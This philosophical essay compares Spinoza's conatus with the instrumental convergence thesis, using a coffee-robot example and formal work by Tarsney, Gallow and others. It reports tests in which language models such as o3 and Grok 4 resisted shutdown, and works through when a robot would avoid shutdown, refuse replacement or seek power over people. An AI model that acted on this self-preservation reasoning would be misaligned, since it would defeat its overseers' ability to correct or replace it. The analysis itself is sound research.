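*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, goes further and argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to keep their goals at all. If that is right, a robot that let its goal be changed from fetching coffee to fetching tea would not be instrumentally irrational. Still, until the change happens, the robot's goal is to fetch coffee, and it can foresee that it will fetch less coffee afterward. This seems to give it some reason to avoid the change, at least if doing so takes little effort.

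### What the argument assumes

The argument works only if achieving the agent's goal depends on what happens later. A program that aims only to give the best answer to the current question has no reason to avoid being switched off tomorrow. The goal should also concern the world outside the agent. Omohundro imagines a chess robot whose goal is to raise the number in its own register of wins. It could change the number without playing any chess, so its behaviour would be hard to predict from what chess requires. It might still protect itself, but only to protect the register.

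The agent also needs foresight. An ordinary coffee machine can't make coffee when unplugged, but it cannot represent being unplugged or compare one future with another, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to resist being unplugged. Bostrom expects the thesis to be more useful for predicting more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to recognise what would help them.

Finally, there must be no better way to achieve the goal. The robot protects itself because its owner would probably not fetch the coffee without it. If an equally reliable replacement were available, the robot would no longer have this reason to protect itself.

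When these conditions hold and nothing counteracts the reason, the argument is hard to fault. But Omohundro and Bostrom want to predict what agents will do when we know hardly anything about their goals. Several researchers have tried to find out how far mathematics can support that prediction.

### A universe made of regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and its resources determine which actions it can take. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its utility.

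They then ask whether the agent will leave such a region alone. Suppose it can take resources from the region by a plan that eventually returns at least as much as it uses, as solar panels eventually generate the energy used to make them. Suppose also that these resources would let it achieve more elsewhere than it ever could without them. Then every best plan includes taking resources from the region. The result still holds if the agent cares slightly about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

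In the simplest example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, ruining it to gain one unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1. With two rows of three bits, the agent might want as many 1s as possible in the first row and not care about the second. If the first row starts as three 0s, the agent will burn the whole second row and use the energy to turn the first row into 1s.

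This supports the claim about resources much better than the claim about survival. The agent in the model is outside its universe, so nothing that happens there can ordinarily destroy it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that they can represent its death only "crudely", by stipulating that in certain states it loses every action that has an effect. The same reasoning then applies, since an agent with fewer useful actions can never do better and will often do worse. They also assume that the agent finds the best plan available, which no real system could always do.

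### Tarsney on survival and power

Tarsney assumes much less about the world and the agent's goals. His agent maximises expected utility, but its utility function is drawn at random to represent our ignorance of what it wants. The draw favours no outcome over any other, rules out no range of preferences, and has no chance of producing an agent indifferent between all outcomes.

He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives a probability to each possible outcome. If one position makes available every lottery that another does, and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first, because the agent loses nothing by doing so and may gain. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even take some risk to get it.

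Survival fits this pattern fairly well. A destroyed agent can do nothing, so destruction leaves only one lottery. Tarsney supposes, as a slight idealisation, that the agent could bring about the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Survival then keeps that lottery available, usually along with many others.

However, the result covers cases where choosing survival over destruction closes off nothing else. Tarsney concedes that real choices nearly always involve a trade-off. The coffee robot gives up its best chance of getting coffee (0.9) when it takes the long route, so neither route offers everything the other does.

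He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what random agents are likely to choose. His proof uses a choice much like this one. Suppose a machine serves tea, coffee, cocoa or soup at random. One button lets you rule out one drink, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets you raise the chance of one drink to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. A man who hates soup and likes everything else should press the first button, which guarantees him a drink he likes, because the second gives him only a 5/6 chance. A man who likes only coffee should press the second, which gives him a 1/2 chance of getting it instead of 1/3. If we don't know whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please, we can't say which button they will probably press.

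The prediction is more reliable when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent would find such power attractive, unless it already expected to do very well or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be relatively uninformative in a world where many agents limit one another's power.

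### Gallow's doubts

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires, but he concludes that we should not think it more likely than not to make choices that promote its survival. He finds no general bias towards resources, technology or better thinking either.

Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he does not value the money more than the time it would take. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources on the way, since you would wait longer for your milk. Bostrom infers that agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things are useful, and Gallow is right that this step needs an argument about what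 agents would give up to get them. The coffee example included such an argument, since the robot gave up little by taking the long route.

Gallow also proves that when two acts in a single decision have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each act. As he says, this alone is no objection to Bostrom, who claims only that some choices are likely. We still need to know what proportion of possible desires favours each act.

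He does find that an agent with random desires will tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and allow it more choices later. So he supports Bostrom on keeping one's goals, unlike *A Timing Problem*, but he rejects the idea of a general bias towards survival.

### Why the results differ

Gallow's and Tarsney's results differ partly because they define outcomes differently. Gallow's agent has desires about whole worlds, meaning complete ways that things could turn out. If the robot had to choose between only two worlds, one in which it stands idle in the hall and one in which it lies in pieces, randomly drawn desires would be equally likely to favour either. Tarsney's idealisation treats the two as the same outcome, so no agent could prefer its own destruction to standing idle.

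The results also depend on what the agent can do afterwards. Suppose that being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the robot choose later among three others. If the random draw favours none of the four, there is a 3/4 chance that the best is among those three, in which case the robot will stay on. This is an example of the bias Gallow finds towards having more choices later, which favours survival only when survival leaves more choices open. A robot that hides from the brother by locking itself in a cupboard permanently may survive for years but have far fewer choices than one that risks going to the café.

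When an agent makes a series of choices, the answer may also depend on how it makes them. In an online discussion of his paper, Gallow distinguishes an agent that settles on a whole plan at the start, and so makes only one choice, between plans, from an agent that decides afresh at each step. When a reader suggested that most random agents would gain control early and use it later, Gallow replied that he was not at all confident what they would do in the case under discussion.

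It therefore seems best to accept Tarsney's result for cases where survival requires giving nothing up and leaves more options open, and Gallow's warning for cases where survival requires a sacrifice. Neither weakens the coffee robot's reason to survive, because we know its goal. Random goals include many that nobody would give a machine, such as being in pieces. People mostly build robots for jobs that take time and need a working robot, so survival should be useful for a larger share of those goals than of random ones. But designers can try to add a goal of allowing shutdown, and drawing goals at random doesn't show how often they will succeed.

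### Tests on language models

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews tests designed so that a shutdown would stop a model from finishing its task. In trials by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 acted to prevent its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it was not told to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it was. A rival explanation is that the instructions were unclear and the model thought the researchers wanted it to finish the task. Clearer wording in October 2025 reduced resistance, but xAI's Grok 4 still resisted in about 90 per cent of runs, so unclear instructions probably do not fully explain the results. In 2026 Anthropic reported that further training had reduced harmful behaviour in a related test of its own from 65 to 19 per cent. Palisade's researchers suggest that training which rewards correct final answers may also teach models to get round obstacles.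 If so, a model could resist shutdown out of habit, without reasoning as the coffee robot does that it cannot finish its task if it is switched off.

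## Machines meant to value their own survival: self-preservation as the basic aim

The coffee robot has a reason to survive only because its owner wants coffee. Some writers instead propose machines whose basic aim is to maintain themselves, or argue that self-maintenance is the only real aim anything has. They are closer to Spinoza than Omohundro or Bostrom are, although most of them start from biology rather than from a proof about essences.

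### A robot with something to lose

In *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) call persisting in one's being the fundamental drive of an embodied agent, and credit Spinoza with the concept. They think engineers shelter today's machines too much by paying for their electricity, replacing worn parts and restarting programs that crash. They argue that a machine with nothing to lose will cope badly with unfamiliar surroundings and may not understand why it should care for itself or anyone else.

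They therefore want agents that meet two conditions, which they name after ideas in Heidegger. The first, "being-in-the-world", is that the agent is part of its environment, which can damage its sensors, its limbs or the program that chooses its actions. The second, "being-towards-death", is that the agent must spend energy to avoid drifting towards a terminal state, which no action can get it out of. In most training simulations, by contrast, an agent that "dies" starts again.

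A delivery robot whose lens gathers dust and whose battery runs down has what Christov-Moore and colleagues call integrity as long as it can still avoid terminal states. In physiology, homeostasis is the way a body keeps things like its temperature within safe limits. Christov-Moore and colleagues use the word to mean actively maintaining integrity, so the robot might interrupt its deliveries to clean its lens while it can still see the charger. Like Spinoza's hungry woman, it has to change its state to persist.

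The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, one of the co-authors, had already connected homeostasis with Spinoza in *Looking for Spinoza* (2003), where he interpreted striving as the dispositions of body and brain that seek survival and well-being, and joy and sorrow as signs of how well the body is regulating itself. In 2019 he and Kingson Man proposed using soft robotics to build machines with something like feelings. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this work and give affect a similar role. An agent's state is positive when its predicted chance of keeping its integrity rises and negative when that chance falls. If the agent cannot soon remedy a fall, it undergoes "stress", a signal to revise its behaviour or its picture of the world.

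A robot that finds a charger when its battery is nearly flat would be in a positive state, while one that has been fully charged all day need not be. This is close to Spinoza's definition of joy as a passage to greater power. But the biological version of conatus covers only things that regulate themselves, whereas Spinoza claimed that everything strives. Engineers would have to build this striving into a machine, so they also have to decide whether to do it.

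### From survival to control

Christov-Moore and colleagues add a second drive, towards empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can influence its future. Daniel Polani, another co-author, helped to define the measure in 2005. It is the most information, in bits, that an agent could pass to its own later observations by choosing its actions. If each action has only one possible result, this equals log₂ N, where N is the number of different results the agent can bring about in the time considered.

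A robot that can reach any of eight rooms in the next minute has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If a wheel jams and it can reach only two, it has 1 bit. Once it is wrecked, every action has the same result, so it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Since a terminal state allows no empowerment, Christov-Moore and colleagues infer that more empowerment generally means a better chance of survival, and that a mortal agent will therefore seek empowerment. They call this a "will-to-power", after Nietzsche, though he saw survival as mostly a by-product of the will to power and they treat control as a means to survival. Their idea is closer to Della Rocca's earlier explanation that people seek more power because they foresee losing some.

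Even if agents with more control tend to survive longer, it does not follow that every gain in control makes an agent safer. A prisoner who gets three meals a day can do very little, yet he may outlive a mountaineer who can go wherever she likes. Christov-Moore and colleagues claim only that control and survival go together on average, which is a reasonable generalisation about animals in a changing world. They point out that sleep reduces an animal's control for a while but helps it live longer.

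### Whether need produces care

Damasio read Spinoza as saying that our need to preserve ourselves obliges us to help preserve other people. Christov-Moore and colleagues hope for something similar in machines. They argue that care can emerge among vulnerable agents without anyone imposing it as a goal.

An agent that aimed only at its own integrity would gain nothing from events after its destruction. This is a problem for the suggestion that a mortal agent can extend its striving beyond its own death by helping others to persist. A dying gardener might train an apprentice for this reason, but she already cares what happens to the garden. If we count the apprentice as part of the agent's "self", we assume the care we were trying to explain.

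They also suggest that, over a long enough period, other agents' welfare affects what an agent can do. This resembles Spinoza's argument from the usefulness of other people, and has a similar limit. A nursing-home robot that depends on a technician for repairs would have a reason, from its own needs, to look after the technician but not the patient it lifts out of bed.

The most promising suggestion is to connect the agents' needs directly, so that one agent's distress disturbs another's equilibrium. Suppose two robots have batteries 10 and 30 units below their ideal charge, and each robot's distress is the square of its shortfall. If the first gives the second 5 units, its own distress rises from 100 to 225, so it will keep the units if it minimises only its own distress. But it will give them away if it minimises the total for both, because the total falls from 1,000 to 850.

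Christov-Moore and colleagues report no experiments of their own, but they cite a simulation by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man (2024) in which two agents each had to maintain homeostasis to survive. Observing a partner's condition was not enough to make an agent help. Agents helped only when the partner's deviation from its healthy state counted in their own drive. In another simulation they cite, an agent was built to seek as varied a future as possible. When a "pet's" states formed part of what the agent represented, it gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move around more.

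These results suggest how one might build a helpful agent, but they count against the idea that need alone makes agents caring. The agents in Yoshida and Man's simulation were vulnerable in every version, and whether they helped depended on whether their drive included the partner. A designer could presumably make an agent care about others without making it fear its own end. The proposal still needs evidence that vulnerability makes such concern stronger or more reliable.

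### A machine that minds being switched off

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a machine motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. The coffee robot shows how much difference this could make. Suppose it values its own survival at v, on the scale where coffee is worth 1. The long route, which avoids the brother who might switch it off, is now better when the chance of meeting him is above

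0.05 ÷ (0.7 + v).

The threshold is about 7 per cent when v = 0, as before, and falls to about 3 per cent when v = 1, so the robot will go out of its way to avoid a smaller danger.

The earlier safeguard, a penalty of 0.7 for avoiding the brother, also fails. It was enough to make the robot submit when he was certain to switch it off. But if survival is worth 1, the long route is worth 0.85 + 1 − 0.7 = 1.15 and the short one only 0.2, so the robot still avoids him. The penalty would have to exceed 1.65 to change that. Designers could raise it, but they would need to know how much the robot valued its survival, and no finite penalty would suffice if it valued survival above everything.

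Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable agent may accept correction because it shares our priorities. They also expect an agent that has experienced irreversible losses to be cautious about drastic actions, because it would have learned that breaking a jar is harder to undo than opening one.

That caution could be valuable, but permanent shutdown is the least reversible event for a mortal agent. The agent might accept a pause if it trusted people to restart it, much as an animal accepts sleep, but still resist being scrapped. Sharing our needs could also make it a rival, since people and robots might depend on the same limited supply of electricity, like Spinoza's neighbours who want the same house.

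Jamie Freestone, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also treats self-perpetuation as basic but draws nearly the opposite lesson for design. He thinks we are safe from rogue AI as long as a system's tasks are unconnected to its survival. He advises against building a machine that is more capable than us and can preserve itself, because it would compete with us for resources. The embodiment proposal would create the connection he wants to avoid. Its defenders can answer that, by Omohundro's argument, almost any long task creates some connection, but this gives us no reason to strengthen it.

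### Striving as an inequality

Yamaki and Churiki (2026), in *Conatus as Viability*, restate Spinoza's doctrine in the language of dynamical systems, the mathematical study of how things change over time. They write P for a system's viability, its capacity to persist, and express striving as

E[dP/dt] ≥ 0.

Here dP/dt is the rate at which viability changes, and E is its expected value, the average over possible outcomes. The system strives if its viability does not fall on average. Joy is a positive dP/dt and sadness a negative one.

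The formula captures Spinoza's view that joy is a change in power rather than an amount of it, and it describes striving, as he does, without attributing a purpose to anything.

However, the inequality leaves out Spinoza's phrase "in so far as it is in itself". Yamaki and Churiki present the inequality as a condition that anything must meet to exist, but someone with an incurable illness may decline for ten years and exist throughout. Suppose her own body's activity would raise her viability by 2 units a year while the disease lowers it by 5. The total change is −3, so she fails the condition, though Spinoza would say she is still striving. A vase that curators keep in perfect condition meets the condition even if the vase contributes nothing. To express Spinoza's claim, we would have to separate a thing's own contribution from outside influences and apply the inequality only to its own contribution.

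Yamaki and Churiki treat an idea as adequate when more accurate prediction increases expected viability. This misses the difference between Spinoza's two tradesmen, who both predict the price correctly and stay in business, though only one understands why the rule works.

For a group, Yamaki and Churiki add up the members' viabilities, together with terms for how much the members help or harm one another. They call an artificial agent virtuous if it helps to keep this total from falling. Suppose a person and a machine each have a viability of 5 and their cooperation adds 1, for a total of 11. The machine then destroys the person, and its own viability rises to 12. Yamaki and Churiki expect agents who gain at the group's expense to undermine themselves too, but here the group's total has grown, so the machine's act does not violate their condition.

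Their rule for a learning agent makes the doctrine even less clear. The agent changes its behaviour whenever it expects its viability to fall, but its viability score may be based on survival, structural integrity or "goal satisfaction". If the score measures coffee delivered, the rule describes the coffee robot, for which survival is only a means to delivering coffee.

### Whether there are any other purposes

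Freestone thinks we should not regard survival as a means to other goals. He describes bacteria that live inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid, where their glow hides the squid from predators below. Each bacterium releases a chemical signal that drifts away in open water but builds up inside the squid and switches on the glow. This elaborate ability exists because it helped the bacteria persist and copy their genes. He concludes that other apparent goals derive from self-perpetuation, since nothing can pursue a goal unless it lasts long enough to do so.

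But something can be necessary for pursuing a goal without being a goal itself. A man has to keep breathing to visit his sister, but he doesn't visit her in order to breathe. The salmon that die after spawning also suggest that evolution favours leaving descendants, even when the individual doesn't survive. Freestone regards goals in nature as partly an illusion, so his argument is better at explaining which abilities remain than what anything wants.

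The British philosopher Nick Land made a bolder claim in a blog post called "Against Orthogonality". He argued against the orthogonality thesis, defended by Bostrom, that intelligence does not determine an agent's final goals. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes Land's central statement that "Omohundro drives", such as self-preservation, "exhaust the domain of real purposes".

Land argues that even his opponents accept that advanced intelligence brings these drives with it. He says that nature has only ever produced final goals through the overgrowth of instrumental ones, and that science gives us no reason to look for purposes outside nature. He knows that people may fare badly if machines pursue only these drives, but he rightly considers this no evidence that he is wrong.

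Spinoza would also reject purposes from outside nature, but his example of the miser, who has come to want money for its own sake, shows why Land's conclusion does not follow. Even if final goals began as means to survival, they are still final goals, and they can work against survival. Land's premise therefore explains how purposes other than the drives can arise.

Pollack accepts that Land may be right about how our values evolved, but denies that Land can know there are no purposes beyond nature. He adds that if there are none, we may choose any goal we like, including loving our neighbours. Spinoza would deny that we choose so freely, though he could agree that the origin of a desire does not determine what we desire.

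Critics on the forum LessWrong replied more directly that the orthogonality thesis already allows that agents with different final goals will share many instrumental ones. To refute the thesis, they argued, Land needs to show that a highly intelligent agent could not keep some other final goal, or would come to abandon it.

Land answers that an intelligence devoted to improving itself will defeat one that serves an outside goal. Jessica Taylor discussed his position sympathetically in *Book review* (2024), but one of her observations weakens this answer. She expects a machine devoted to human good and one devoted to paperclips to agree for a very long time about gathering energy and building computers. If so, both could improve themselves as fast as Land's machine while the contest lasted. Competition would favour the drives they share without removing their different goals.

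Land's better argument adapts a familiar thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he now opposes killing. Land imagines offering him a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he cannot foresee. Land thinks that to refuse it, Gandhi must trust something else more than he trusts intelligence, and that he cannot defend that choice without relying on the thinking he distrusts.

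A LessWrong reader replied that Gandhi could instead look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what preserving his values would involve. Taylor answered that such thinking would itself tend to change his values. Spinoza would sympathise with Land up to a point, since he holds that reason strives only to understand. But he also says that changing into a man would destroy a horse, so he would ask whether the person who took the pill was still Gandhi.

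Taylor rejects both orthogonality and the view that all intelligent agents end up with the same goals. She thinks learning changes the concepts we use to express our values. A child who wants to visit the place where the sun sleeps cannot keep that wish unchanged once she learns some astronomy, but she can't learn from astronomy what to want instead. This is a good objection to treating goals and knowledge as wholly separate, but it doesn't show that every goal will turn into self-preservation. Taylor herself sees no good reason to rule out a machine very close to a single-minded paperclip maker.

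## An agent that could be replaced: where the two accounts part

Suppose the owner of the coffee robot buys a newer robot with the same goal. She has a 0.9 chance of getting coffee if the old robot runs the errand and a 0.95 chance if the new one does. She has power for only one of them, so she has to switch the old one off for good before the new one can start. She lets the old robot decide which of them runs the errand.

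If the old robot wants only that she should have coffee, it should agree, because that raises the chance of coffee from 0.9 to 0.95. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists a similar case among the rare exceptions to self-preservation. Of two AIs with the same goals, the less capable may conclude that it should destroy itself and leave the stronger one in control. The entry puts this under "Pathological Cases", but the coffee robot is reasoning just as it did when it took the long route to avoid the brother. It chooses the plan with the better chance of coffee, even though that plan no longer includes the robot.

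The old robot does have to trust its successor, and Omohundro expects agents to trust themselves more than their copies. Let p be the probability that the new robot really has the goal of fetching coffee. If it doesn't, the owner gets coffee only if she goes out for it herself, which has a probability of 0.2. Handing over is worth 0.95p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.75p, which is more than 0.9 only if p is above 14/15, or about 93 per cent. So a fairly small doubt is enough to make the old robot refuse. If the owner wanted to replace it because she had switched to tea, it would have no reason to agree.

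The earlier result about survival also doesn't cover this case. Tarsney assumed that an agent could survive, do nothing, and still get whatever would follow from its destruction. Here, if the old robot stays on and does nothing, the new one never starts, and nobody gets the 0.95 chance.

A robot that valued its own survival for its own sake might decide differently. On the scale where coffee is worth 1, it would refuse to be replaced if it valued its survival at more than 0.05, however much it trusted the new robot. Both kinds of robot may resist an ordinary shutdown, so the offer of a reliable replacement is a better way to tell them apart.

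### Why nothing strives for its own replacement

Spinoza comes closest to this case in the proof of Part 4, proposition 60, where he discusses pleasures that strengthen one part of the body at the expense of the rest. He argues that the stronger part will not try to give up its power so that the other parts can do its work. That would require a power to destroy its own power, which the doctrine of striving rules out. The old robot would need the same impossible power to strive for its own replacement.

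The robot's owner presses the switch, so the cause of its destruction is external, as Part 3, proposition 4 requires. But by proposition 6 each thing strives to persist as far as it can, and the robot could persist by saying no, whereas Seneca was going to die whatever he chose.

Spinoza doesn't have to predict that the robot will refuse. He could say that its builders gave it a goal that works against its nature, much as the miser's experiences with money turned his striving towards the wrong object. The robot might then agree, but its own nature would not fully explain why. So we could not decide between the two accounts by watching what the robot did.

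The two accounts also differ on what counts as success. On the instrumental account, it matters only that the owner gets her coffee, not which robot brings it. Spinoza measures a thing's power by the effects that its own nature explains, so the coffee the new robot brings counts toward the new robot's power. In a corollary to Part 3, proposition 55, he argues that nobody desires a power that belongs to another's nature and is foreign to his own, which is why we don't envy trees for being tall or lions for being brave. The old robot can't count the extra 0.05 as an increase in its own power, though the corollary doesn't rule out its wanting the new robot to succeed.

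A defender of rational self-sacrifice could start from there, with the case of two chemists who catch the disease they are trying to cure. They have one dose of medicine that would save either of them, and the younger woman is more likely to finish the work. The older one gives her the dose and dies. In Spinoza's terms, the older chemist may have acted from nobility, and from a rational preference for a greater future good over a lesser present one. If she thinks of the two of them as forming one mind and one body, as Spinoza says people should wish to do, her colleague's discovery is partly hers. Even his argument against lying does not count against her, since everyone could openly follow the rule that the dose goes to whoever is more likely to find the cure.

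This defence only partly succeeds. The future good that reason prefers must be good for the person choosing, and she will not be alive to enjoy it. Spinoza's main proof that we should want others to understand depends on their being useful to us, and her colleague will be of no use to her once she is dead. The appeal to a larger whole conflicts with proposition 60, since a part does not give up its power for the sake of the other parts. A team of chemists might count as one individual that keeps its form while its members change, as a body does when it replaces old parts. The team's striving would then explain the sacrifice, but it would still be a cause outside the woman who dies.

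So Spinoza can accept that she wants her colleague to live, but not that her own nature might lead her to prefer her colleague's life to her own. That is a weakness in his account, because she seems to understand what she is doing at least as well as the healthy man who enjoys his dinner.

### The two accounts compared

| | Spinoza's striving | Convergent instrumental drive |
|---|---|---|
| Why a thing preserves itself | Striving to persist is its essence | Surviving helps it to achieve a goal |
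| Which things do so | Everything, including stones | Agents with goals and some foresight |
| Whether a designer could remove the tendency | Only by destroying the thing | Yes, for example by adding another goal |
| What the thing keeps intact | Its nature | Its final goal |
| Whether it seeks more power | Yes, as part of persisting | Yes, when the power is worth its cost |

The replacement case depends mainly on whether survival is a means to something else. If it is, a better means, such as the new robot, can take its place. For Spinoza, self-preservation is never a means to anything else, so no better means could replace it.

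Spinoza's claim also covers far more things than the instrumental argument does. For him, even a coffee machine strives to persist, although it has no goals. The instrumental argument doesn't apply to the machine, or even to some agents. The LessWrong Wiki mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible and another that aims to be as unintelligent as possible. Spinoza could not treat an agent that wanted to be unintelligent as an exception, so he would look for the outside cause that had overcome it.

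Designers have much more freedom on the instrumental account. Bostrom notes that they may build an agent that places no final value on its own survival, and they can try to outweigh any instrumental reason it has to survive. On Spinoza's account, they could oppose a thing's striving with something stronger, but they could not remove the striving without destroying the thing.

The two accounts differ over what a thing will protect, most clearly when someone offers to add to what it wants or can do. Omohundro thinks a chess robot would resist a change that made it want to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Spinoza would probably count the second game as a gain, since he thinks a body benefits from being capable of more things. He also expects our desires to change while our nature stays the same. For example, he observes that a dish we longed for can disgust us once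 we are full, because eating has changed the condition of the body. By contrast, an agent whose final goal was to calculate the digits of pi for ever, one of Bostrom's examples, would never be full in this sense.

One of Bostrom's ideas might bring the two accounts together. Advanced programs might copy themselves and swap memories so freely that it would make more sense to tell them apart by their goals than by their bodies. Preserving a goal would then be a key part of survival, and one could say the old robot lives on in the new one. Spinoza would not accept this, because he thinks one of two men with the same essence can perish while the other lives. By the same reasoning, even an exact copy of the old robot would be a different thing.

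In both accounts an agent seeks power, but for different reasons. Omohundro's chess robot wants money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to rob banks, unless it would lose too many games by doing so. For Spinoza, gaining power is part of persisting in one's being and needs no further purpose. The power he values most is understanding, and he thinks people who know the true use of money live content with little (appendix to Part 4, section 29).

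### What they share

Despite these differences, neither account assumes an instinct for survival. Omohundro's chess robot doesn't have to fear death or descend from ancestors that survived because they feared it. Spinoza doesn't assume this fear either, since he applies his doctrine to stones. Both accounts therefore lead us to expect self-preservation in beings with little else in common, such as a horse and a philosopher, or a chess robot and a machine that makes paperclips.

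Both also move from survival to power. In *Striving*, Viljanen says Spinoza's doctrine amounts to a principle of power enhancement. Tarsney comes close to this when he explains that survival is useful because an agent has at least some power to pursue its goals while it lives and loses all of it when it dies.

The two accounts also partly agree about how such a being will treat everything else. Spinoza lets us use or destroy anything in nature except other people. LessWrong Wiki quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that an AI neither loves nor hates you, "but you are made of atoms it can use for something else". The attitude is much the same, except that Yudkowsky includes people among the things to be used.

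### What greater understanding changes

On the instrumental account, an agent that learns more gets better at achieving its final goal but has no general reason to change it. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to revise its instrumental goals constantly as it learns, while trying to keep its final goals the same.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work, supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and we would still remember to grow food and eat. An agent that wanted paperclips without payment would face the same practical questions and could answer them just as well. It could learn physics without being curious, because it could see that physics would help.

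The entry contrasts this view with what it calls inevitablist claims. One is that any AI, whatever its design, will end up pursuing only its own survival. Another is that an AI built to make paperclips would think about its goal, decide the goal was stupid, and come to value all sapient life. Spinoza comes close to holding both, since he thinks that everything strives to persist and that a mind that understands will want other people to understand too.

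Spinoza can combine them because he does not separate knowing from wanting as sharply as the instrumental account does. He holds that a mind that reasons strives only to understand (Part 4, proposition 26), and that its knowledge of good and evil is itself a kind of joy or sadness. David Hume later argued that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom says that Hume's view would support the orthogonality thesis, though the thesis does not depend on it.

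Some everyday evidence supports Spinoza. A sailor may learn astronomy to navigate and end up staying awake to look at Saturn. But he was probably curious before he went to sea, so his case doesn't show that astronomy would have the same effect on a mind with no curiosity.

### Whether a more intelligent machine would be more moral

To conclude from Spinoza's argument that an artificial agent would treat us better as it became more intelligent, we would need at least the following premises:

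(1) The agent is a single thing with a nature of its own.

(2) As it becomes more intelligent, it gains adequate ideas as well as better predictions.

(3) Insofar as it has adequate ideas, it wants understanding for its own sake.

(4) This desire is stronger than the goal its designers gave it.

(5) Its nature agrees with ours closely enough that it benefits when we understand more.

Premise (1) is doubtful for a program that runs in thousands of copies, but it may be true of a single robot. Premise (2) is plausible for some kinds of work. A machine that finds a new proof and can justify every step seems to have what Spinoza's second tradesman has and the first lacks.

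A defender of Spinoza might say that a machine which cares only about paperclips does not truly understand anything. But this makes Spinoza's view less useful for predicting what machines will do. Arbital points out that if an agent can build structures around a star to capture its energy, it makes no practical difference whether we define the agent as intelligent. If "understanding" excludes such an agent by definition, the claim that understanding improves character gives us no reason to expect anything good from that agent.

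Premise (3) depends on the proof of proposition 26. The proof concerns the mind insofar as it understands clearly, so if it works for human minds, it should work for any mind that reasons.

Spinoza gives us reason to doubt premise (4), since he thinks passions often defeat the desires that come from knowledge. A very intelligent paperclip maker might resemble the miser who knows that coal would do him more good but still keeps his coins. Its case could be worse, because the miser's greed came from outside him, whereas designers might make the pursuit of paperclips part of the machine's nature. In the scholium to Part 3, proposition 57, Spinoza says that each individual lives content with its own nature and rejoices in it. If so, such a machine might take as much joy in paperclips as a horse takes in being a horse, and understanding itself better would not make it want anything else.

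### Whether its nature would agree with ours

There is a fair case for premise (5) if the machine does want to understand. A machine could learn a proof without taking it away from us. Spinoza allows friendship only between human beings because we *know of* no other minds in nature that we can rejoice in. That could change if somebody built one.

However, a machine could reason as we do and still have little use for us. For Spinoza, usefulness depends on agreement in nature, and nothing agrees better with a thing than others of its own kind (appendix, section 9). A machine's copies would agree in nature with it far more than we would. If joining with an individual of the same nature doubles one's power, as he argues, a machine has a reason to make another like itself. A machine that could reason a million times faster than we can might gain nothing from teaching us geometry.

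The machine's relation to us might then be like ours to horses and cows. Since Spinoza holds that right extends as far as power, a machine more powerful than we are would have more right over us than we had over it. It might look after us only while it needed people to repair it. Spinoza could advise us to make ourselves useful to it or to keep it weaker than we are, but he could not say that it wronged us.

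Spinoza also warns that someone who lives among beings very unlike himself can hardly adapt to them without changing a great deal (appendix, section 7). If people and machines had to live together, the weaker side would presumably change more.

Spinoza's argument therefore carries over to artificial agents that reason, want above all to understand, and need companions like us. Greater intelligence does not ensure that they will want understanding more than anything else, and it may make them need us less.
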